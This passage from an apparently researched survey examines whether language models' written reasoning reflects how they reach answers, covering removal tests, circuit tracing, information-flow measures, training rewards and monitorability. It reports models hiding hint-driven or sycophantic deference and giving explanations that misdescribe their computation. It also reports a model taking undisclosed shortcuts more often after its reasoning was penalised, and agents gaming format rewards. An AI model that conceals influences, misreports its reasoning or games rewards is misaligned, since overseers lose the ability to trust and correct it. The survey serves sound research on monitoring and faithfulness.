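Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the sentence y after the preceding text x, and β controls the shape of the loss. The loss falls as the altered model assigns the sentence a lower probability. To preserve the model's ability to write explanations, a second term penalizes changes to its predictions on sentences from other traces, and the training targets only content words.

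Tutek and colleagues checked that the procedure did only limited damage to the model. For LLaMA-3-8B on the ARC science questions, it reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by 43.2% on average, while 98.3% of answers to a set of other questions stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

They call a trace faithful if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. The table compares the results of this test with those of the added-mistakes test on two of their four datasets. Each figure is the share of traces whose answer changed.

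| Model | ARC, sentence removed | ARC, mistake added | StrategyQA, sentence removed | StrategyQA, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 39.6% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4% | 31.1% | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 31.6% | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 49.7% |

Removal changed more answers than adding mistakes did in 12 of 16 comparisons across the four datasets. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit, because a model may have a second route to the same answer or the training may fail to remove the information. Answers also changed more often when the removal was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935, which they read as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. Stronger training could also change answers by doing more damage elsewhere in the model, although their checks on other questions make this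 less likely.

The method tests whether the content of a sentence is linked to the model's stored knowledge, which editing the text cannot test. But it doesn't test whether the model combined the sentences in the order it wrote them. A sentence that only states the answer can also pass, because making "the answer is B" less probable may well stop the model from answering B. A trace passes if any one of its sentences passes, so it can pass even if the rest of it is false or it leaves out a hint.

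Tutek and colleagues' largest restriction is to include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. They need this restriction because they test the altered model without written reasoning. It excludes every case in which writing out the steps changed the answer, which is where the text is most likely to be part of the process.

Human readers were poor at picking out the sentences that mattered. Participants rated how well sentences from 100 examples supported the answer, and their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of removing those sentences.

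### Tracing the steps inside a model

In *circuit tracing*, researchers try to follow the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

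For the sum 36 + 59, they found two routes working in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used the last digits, with a feature that works like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the routes gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They traced the computation again for this conversation and found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations but learned to add through a separate process that nobody had described to it.

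This is strong evidence that a correct and plausible explanation can misdescribe a computation. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because Claude gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it might have used those words to get 95, in which case its explanation would have been largely true.

In other cases, the obvious explanation was closer to the truth. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, along with a more direct route. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The explanation that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin would therefore be true of one route to the answer but omit the more direct one.

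Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model also copies the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why the original moved information from one word to another.

The researchers check that a traced mechanism belongs to the original model by suppressing or replacing features in that model, and they consider the effect on its output the most important evidence. Parcalabescu and Frank's contrast between comparing outputs and looking inside the model is therefore less sharp than it appears. The Sacramento experiment also compares two outputs, but it changes a specific internal state instead of a written word, so it can support a claim about that state.

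### Measuring the flow of information

Some recent measures ask what information the answer takes from the prompt and from the trace, without identifying the mechanism. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, hold that what matters for the answer should pass from the prompt P to the chain of thought C and from there to the answer A. They set three requirements:

- *Sufficiency*: the trace nearly determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low.
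- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

They estimate sufficiency with a separate language model that reads only the trace. For the other two, one method blocks the model's access to part of the text while it produces the answer, and measures how far its predictions move:

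direct effect of the prompt = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

necessity of the trace = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *Walk the Talk?*. With only two options, if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with full access but 0.5 without the prompt, the direct effect is about 0.37. A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and a high necessity score.

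The other method uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the internal representation of each token. If gₜ is the size of the gradient at token t, the trace's share is the sum of gₜ over the trace divided by the sum over all the text. A high share for the trace indicates that the trace was necessary for the answer, and a high share for the prompt indicates that the model bypassed the trace.

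Jia and colleagues checked the measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. The necessity score based on blocking the trace incorrectly ranked DeepSeek higher, and the corresponding direct-effect score became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer.

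Checking a measure on two models can show that it is bad but gives little evidence that it is good, since a measure with no value would still rank the two correctly half the time. The measures were also compared against disclosure, which the judges read from the outputs. Gradient shares might also favour longer traces because they contain more tokens to add up. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

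Meeting all three requirements does not guarantee disclosure. If a hidden instruction from the landlord's agency shapes the whole case for renewing the lease, and that case leads to the recommendation, the information has passed through the trace as required, but the tenant can't learn about the instruction by reading the trace.

Liu and colleagues turn their measure of unfaithful dependence between steps into a score. D₁ is how much the model's predictions for a step change without the earlier steps it does not need, and D₂ is how much they change again without the needed ones. The local unfaithfulness of the step is

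D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If D₁ is 0.2 and D₂ is 1.8, for example, 10% of the step's dependence is on material that its stated argument doesn't use. For a global score, they add up D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the answer before dividing. Their framework's second dimension is efficiency, measured by how much of the total dependence belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer.

The scores were tested by giving Qwen3-30B private information that it was told not to mention. When the model was told that an expert endorsed its original answer, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, but the global score did not rise. When the model was instead given an outline of intermediate goals, the global score rose from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles.

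The increases occur where expected, but most are small. They may also be indirect, since the score cannot measure the prompt's influence. A model that copies an endorsed answer depends less on its written steps, which lowers D₂ and raises the ratio even if D₁ stays the same.

The method also relies on another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to decide which steps depend on which others. Two other models mostly agreed with its choices on MATH, with an average overlap score of about 0.92 out of 1. This is evidence that the method is consistent, but the models could all make the same mistakes about what a step requires.

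### What the trace would have to describe

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text is part of the process, because the model reads what it has already written when computing each new token. In a long calculation, a written intermediate result, such as 12, can serve as working memory. Editing that number then directly tests how later steps use earlier ones. Tests on the text provide little evidence about how the model computes each token.

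A model's written steps and its answer can influence each other. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the word "rabbit", which later ended the line, and changing those features changed the ending. They found such planning in about half the poems they examined. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, compares this to a mathematics problem in which Claude settled on a number and then found steps that led to it. In such a case, the final answer might depend on the written steps, which an editing test would detect, but the steps would also depend on an answer the model had already chosen.

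Even with a complete map of the computation, researchers would have to decide how closely an explanation must match it to count as faithful. "I added 36 and 59" is true of Claude's mechanism. "I added the ones digits" is partly true, because one route did combine the 6 and the 9. "I carried the 1" appears to be false, since neither route contained such a step. If a faithful explanation had to describe every feature, no readable explanation would be faithful. If it only had to name the operation, Claude's claim about carrying would not make its explanation unfaithful.

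A reasonable standard is to judge an explanation by what it implies about causes. Someone who says that the state containing Dallas is Texas, and so the capital is Austin, implies that a different state would have led to a different capital. Replacing the Texas features tested that implication and supported it, even though the explanation didn't describe any neurons. Similarly, "I carried the 1" implies that the tens digit depends on an intermediate result, which a researcher can look for.

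The right level of detail also depends on the reader's purpose. A loan applicant needs to know whether her debts led to the refusal, but not how the model added them up. A developer investigating why a model makes mistakes in addition needs to know about the two routes. For a sentence such as "the flat is near her work, so she should renew", researchers can at least test whether the flat's distance from her work affected the advice, but it is much less clear what internal state would correspond to the "so".

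## Which kind of faithfulness to train and check for

A loan applicant and a developer can want different levels of detail from the same explanation, but anyone who trains a model has to choose a standard for scoring its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The definition of faithfulness used in the reward function therefore determines which reasoning traces the model learns to write.

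In the earlier example, a user asked about four pens at 3 euros each and a 20-euro note, then added "I think it's 8". The table applies three possible rewards to the five traces from that example. The first reward goes to a correct answer, the second to grounded, valid steps that lead to the answer, and the third to a trace that lets a reader predict what the model would have answered if the user had suggested 9.

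| | What the model did | Correct answer | Consistent steps | Predictable from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worked through correct steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Copied the user's 8 and wrote correct steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Multiplied wrongly and answered 6 | No | No | Yes |
| D | Misread the price and answered 4 | No | No | Yes |
| E | Copied the user's 8 after steps that lead to 6 | Yes | No | Perhaps |

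Training on correct answers or on consistent steps would reinforce B as much as A. Training on predictability would reinforce C and D, which are honest but wrong, so a developer would not train on predictability alone. E is borderline because an alert reader might notice that the 8 matches the user's remark rather than the steps.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

Developers commonly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) write in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* that this lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy holds steady. They credit the result to Han and colleagues, who inserted flawed arguments into models' reasoning. The range matches that study's results for two model families, in which faithfulness fell 13.8 points for MiMo-7B and 10.5 for Olmo-3-7B when reinforcement learning followed supervised training.

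The 10 to 14% drop mixes the two senses of faithfulness, because the test requires both consistent output and an effect from the inserted argument. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, so the drop mainly shows that these models dealt less openly with an inserted argument. It does not show that 10 to 14% more of their ordinary traces misreport how they reached an answer.

Basu and Chakraborty's own test led them to nearly the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes reasoning genuine. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and asked the model for its answer again. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative, this changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.4.

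The o4-mini result is hard to accept, however. When the prompt contained the review and a single sentence of the reasoning, o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Random guesses between "positive" and "negative" would have matched that answer about half the time, so many of the replies were probably missing or unreadable.

Training on correctness has a smaller effect on disclosure. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus this way. Accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.9 percentage points on average. Among answers that changed after a hint, the share that the models attributed to the hint fell by 1.8 points.

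*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* offers an explanation for such mixed results. When its researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of them. In 17 of the 40, a second model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning raised accuracy about as much. The model evidently didn't need the reasoning for those tasks, so rewarding correct answers did little to shape it. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Adding the two measures to the reward improved them without reducing accuracy.

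### Rewarding consistent steps

The consistency sense is easier to turn into a reward, because a program or another language model can score the text. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this for search agents, which alternate between writing thoughts, searching and reading the results before they answer. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

- *Think-search*: the search query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought raises.
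- *Information-think*: the next thought makes proper use of what the search returned.
- *Think-answer*: the last thought supports the final answer.

Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. An agent meets all three criteria if it writes that it needs the winner's name, searches for it, notes that the documents name Wilhelm Röntgen, and answers "Röntgen". One existing agent often failed the second criterion. After receiving the documents, it again wrote that it needed to find the winner and started another search.

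Zhou and colleagues' reward is

R = 1.0 × (correct answer) + 0.05 × (information-think) + 0.02 × (think-answer).

They gave think-search faithfulness no weight because existing agents already scored well on it. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores information-think faithfulness. For the think-answer score, a program checks whether the answer's words appear in the last thought. The weights are small because larger ones reduced performance. For the first pass through the data, they rewarded the agent only for correct answers, then phased in the other rewards. In a comparison using only the information-think reward, applying it from the start led to higher faithfulness but lower accuracy scores.

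The table shows averages over seven question-answering datasets.

| Reward | Correct answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Correct answers and information-think | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Correct answers and both faithfulness rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The paper's headline gains of about 14% and 7.7% are relative improvements over the first row, equal to 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. The think-answer reward added almost nothing to the gains from the information-think reward.

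The second row shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss changes in an agent's behavior. When a reward for correct formatting was added, the agent answered about as well as before, but it often skipped discussing the documents and kept searching until it reached the limit.

Zhou and colleagues cite research on faithfulness to the model's internal process, but their criteria compare one piece of text with another. An agent that remembered Röntgen from its training data and then summarized the documents accurately would earn the full reward.

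In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) use questions that require combining facts from several documents. They removed a necessary document from some questions, so the right response to those was "I don't know". Their reward depends on the model's performance before training. If x₀ is its initial share of correct responses and y₀ its initial share of wrong answers, a correct response receives y₀, an unnecessary refusal receives 0 and a wrong answer receives −x₀.

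For a model that starts with 68% correct and 16% wrong, the reward is +0.16 for a correct answer and −0.68 for a wrong one. On an answerable question, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.16) ≈ 81%. The reward therefore discourages guessing, and does so more strongly in models that are already accurate.

A second mechanism assigns credit to individual steps. A verifier sets V to 1 if a step rests on the evidence needed for the question and to 0 if not. The training update for that step is then multiplied by

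- V + α(1 − V), if the response scored above the average for its group
- (1 − V) + αV, if it did not.

The best results came with α = 0, where a lucky correct answer does not reinforce the unsupported steps before it and a wrong answer does not penalize the supported ones.

While Qwen2.5-7B trained with FaithRL, its share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The share did not rise meaningfully with two methods that rewarded only outcomes. Across three datasets and two base models, FaithRL gave 4.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers than those methods and 1.6 points more correct ones. The gain in correct answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, since Qwen's average barely changed.

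The reward favours supported steps, so a rise in them is unsurprising. The results on mathematics, which was not in the training data, are more informative. On GSM8K, the figure for faithful steps in correctly solved problems was 68.3%, compared with 52.3% for an outcome-only method. However, the judge compared each sentence with a reference solution, so it may have marked down valid solutions that used a different approach.

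FaithRL needs training data that identifies the evidence necessary for each question. Its formal definition counts a step as supported as long as the step stays within that evidence. A step that uses the right document but draws the wrong conclusion from it could therefore still count as supported, whereas other step verifiers check for invalid conclusions.

Neither method tests whether the model used its steps to reach the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only the generated text, so it can give a high score to a plausible but unfaithful explanation. One remedy the survey describes is to also give the reward model information about what influenced the answer inside the model that generated it.

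### Rewarding an accurate report

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a reader predict how the model would answer a different version of the question. When the difference is a planted cue, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as a user's opinion, and keep the original as the comparison.
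2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

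For successful reasoning r⁺ and misleading reasoning r⁻, each with its answer, the training loss is approximately

L = −R log p(r⁺) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻)).

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

In one example, a user says she ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. She adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and again answered no. The model was still as deferential as before, but a reader could now see this in its reasoning. Hase and Potts intend this result, because their reward is not meant to encourage or discourage following a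 cue.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the simulator's detection of answers driven by planted cues from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions, training scored about 35 points higher than the best prompt-based alternative on a combined measure of detection and false alarms. The improvement extended to cues absent from training. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

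It extended less well to other kinds of influence. When the cue argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's combined score rose only from 53% to 57%, whereas it rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. For more varied questions written by a language model, prediction accuracy improved by about 2 points. On two of four datasets, it improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on varied questions. So far, there is evidence that a model can learn to report a particular family of influences, but not that it learns to report its influences in general.

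Predictability also depends on how consistently a model behaves. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that training for shorter reasoning mostly lowered scores on prediction tests, mainly because the models answered less consistently. If a model often changes its answer at random, a reader cannot predict what it will do next, even from a perfectly accurate trace.

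Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a more general objective. Ordinary training scores each response separately, whereas theirs also scores how a model's responses fit together:

maximize L(θ) + λ × average of φ.

Here L is the ordinary training objective for a model with parameters θ, and λ sets the weight of consistency. In the simplest case, φ is 0 when a group of responses is consistent and −1 when it is not.

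To test a chain of thought, they suggest changing the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model tells the tenant to renew her lease because the rent is below the local average, a researcher can raise the rent well above the average and ask again. If the model still gives the same advice, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

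This check can show that a factor cited in the trace did not influence the advice, but it may miss an influence that the trace leaves out. If a hidden instruction from the landlord's agency decided the advice and the trace didn't mention it, nobody would know to vary it. Hase and Potts's method can also miss an influence, because the researchers choose the changes and may not think of the one that matters.

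A developer can also make a model's report and behaviour agree by changing either one. If a model says it ignored a professor's opinion but followed it, training can teach it to admit the influence or to ignore the opinion. Pres and colleagues see uses for both. An auditor would want to know which had changed, because only the corrected report reveals how the model behaved before training.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on consistency through useless behaviour, such as giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They therefore recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpfulness. GPT-2, for example, got a perfect score on the hint test by hardly ever changing its answer. Pres and colleagues also cite research in which consistency training made flattery of users worse. Their proposal is mainly an argument for a research programme, and Parcalabescu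 and Frank's distinction still applies, because a model can learn to agree with itself without reporting its internal process.

### Whether gains carry over

If the tests measured the same quality, training a model to do better on one would improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with a method called FaithMATE. They sampled several traces for each question and scored them with one test. With one training method, they trained the model towards the highest-scoring trace, and with a second, they also trained it away from the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained models with the other tests.

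They compare *contextual* tests, which mostly edit the written reasoning, with *parametric* tests, which remove a step's content from the model's parameters. Both are meant to measure whether the written reasoning accurately reports the model's internal process, so "contextual faithfulness" here does not mean agreement with a supplied document.

| Trained on | Then tested on | Cases that improved |
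|---|---|---|
| A contextual test | Parametric tests | 40 of 48 |
| A parametric test | Contextual tests, science questions | 24 of 30 |
| A parametric test | Contextual tests, logic questions | 23 of 25 |
| A test that edits the reasoning | Another such test, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| A test that edits the reasoning | Another such test, logic questions | 51 of 72 |

Training on parametric tests carried over to other tests most reliably. Among the tests that edit the reasoning, training on one improved scores on another in little more than half of cases, and half is what one would expect if improvements and declines were equally likely. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes lowered its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. These two tests may conflict, because a model passes the mistakes test by changing its answer and the paraphrasing test by keeping it.

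The counts include very small improvements. The average gain was 0.020 with the more effective training method and 0.013 with the other, on tests whose scores mostly range from −1 to 1. Combining two separately trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B raised its early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 but moved its paraphrasing score further from the ideal value of 0.

Sun and colleagues also read some of the traces that had improved. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health while arguing that the trip's benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. Many of the shared gains came with better agreement between reasoning and answer, so consistency and causal reliance can improve together. The study did not include hint tests, so it does not show whether disclosure improves too. Jia and colleagues,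 who both train models and test them for information flow, do track how often their models mention hints.

Sivakumaran and colleagues provide some evidence on disclosure. They cut a model's trace after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length and had three "listener" models continue from each point. The model earned a reward whenever a listener reached the same answer as it did. This reward is closer to the consistency sense of faithfulness, because it encourages arguments that others can follow. In the pen example, the listeners would probably reach 8 from trace B as easily as from A.

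Even so, training Qwen3-14B on this reward alone made it attribute changed answers to hints 4.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, but a separate round of training on correct answers restored it and kept much of the gain in attribution. A program detected the attributions by searching for preset words, and Young's comparison of classifiers showed how much the choice of detection method can affect the result.

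### When training discourages disclosure

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

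The penalty went wrong because it discouraged the model from admitting shortcuts. Hase and Potts avoid this by rewarding the model for admitting an influence, whether or not the influence was a good one. A developer who wants fewer shortcuts can penalize the shortcut itself where the output or the agent's actions reveal it, without penalizing the model's description of it.

Rewards for consistent steps could cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a model tries one case, finds no solution and writes, "I will guess that there are no others." That step is honest but unsupported, so a reward for supported steps would favour a trace with a better-looking argument. Ideally, the model would learn to find a real argument or admit that the question remains open, but if it can't find an argument, it might instead learn to leave out the word "guess".

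### Matching the standard to the purpose

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* argues that no single form of explanation or evaluation metric is enough for every task. The choice depends on what the reader will do with the reasoning.

A user checking an answer mostly needs the reasoning to be logically consistent. For example, someone who asks a search agent who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics wants to see that the documents name Röntgen and that the answer follows from them. Training for information-think faithfulness makes this easier to check, and it doesn't matter to the user if the model already knew the name. When the stated steps don't settle the answer, as in the advice about renewing a lease, the user also needs the model to report what led it to that answer.

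A developer debugging a model needs causal reliance. If the agent names the wrong physicist, its trace may suggest that it misread a document, but the developer has to check by correcting the misreading in the trace and rerunning the rest. If the answer stays wrong, the fault is probably elsewhere. Traces like C and D in the pen example are especially useful for debugging because each points to the error that produced the answer. A developer should therefore be cautious about a reward that makes traces look better without improving the answers.

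Auditing a model's motives is the hardest task. An auditor may want to know whether the model took a shortcut, deferred to a user or followed a hidden instruction. She cannot learn this by confirming that the model's argument is valid, or even that its answer depended on the argument, because any of these influences may have shaped the argument itself. She needs the model to disclose the influence, or some other way to detect it.

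Researchers disagree about how much disclosure to require. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought should count as an explanation only if it includes every critical cause of the answer. Others ask only for *monitorability*, which means that a reader can detect a particular kind of behaviour from the reasoning. Hase and Potts measure it by comparing a monitor given the reasoning with one given only the question and the answer.

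Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. In trace E, the steps lead to 6 but the answer matches the user's 8, so a monitor may suspect copying even though the trace contains no mention of it. METR found the same in larger experiments, where OpenAI's o3 detected nearly all uses of a clue, including many that were not acknowledged in the traces.

Barez and colleagues' standard is the right one for a doctor who reads one trace to learn why a model suggested a diagnosis. She will assume that anything missing from the trace did not matter, and she could be wrong about that trace even if the average detection rate is good. Monitorability is enough for a company that scans thousands of traces for a known kind of misconduct, if it has measured how often its monitor misses a case.

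That measurement applies only to the behaviours, models and monitors tested. Hase and Potts's training barely helped with cues against an answer, and Gema and colleagues' monitors had trouble with preferences that came from a software tool. An auditor who doesn't know which influence to look for can't rely on such results and needs something closer to Barez and colleagues' standard.

The auditor should also ask whether the developer used the same test in training. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly on attributing its answers to hints, the attribution rate on their hardest set of reasoning problems rose from 56.7% to 71.2%, while accuracy fell from 31.3% to 26.1%. After such training, a high score on that test is weak evidence that the model reports other influences, so the auditor needs to plant influences that the developer did not use.
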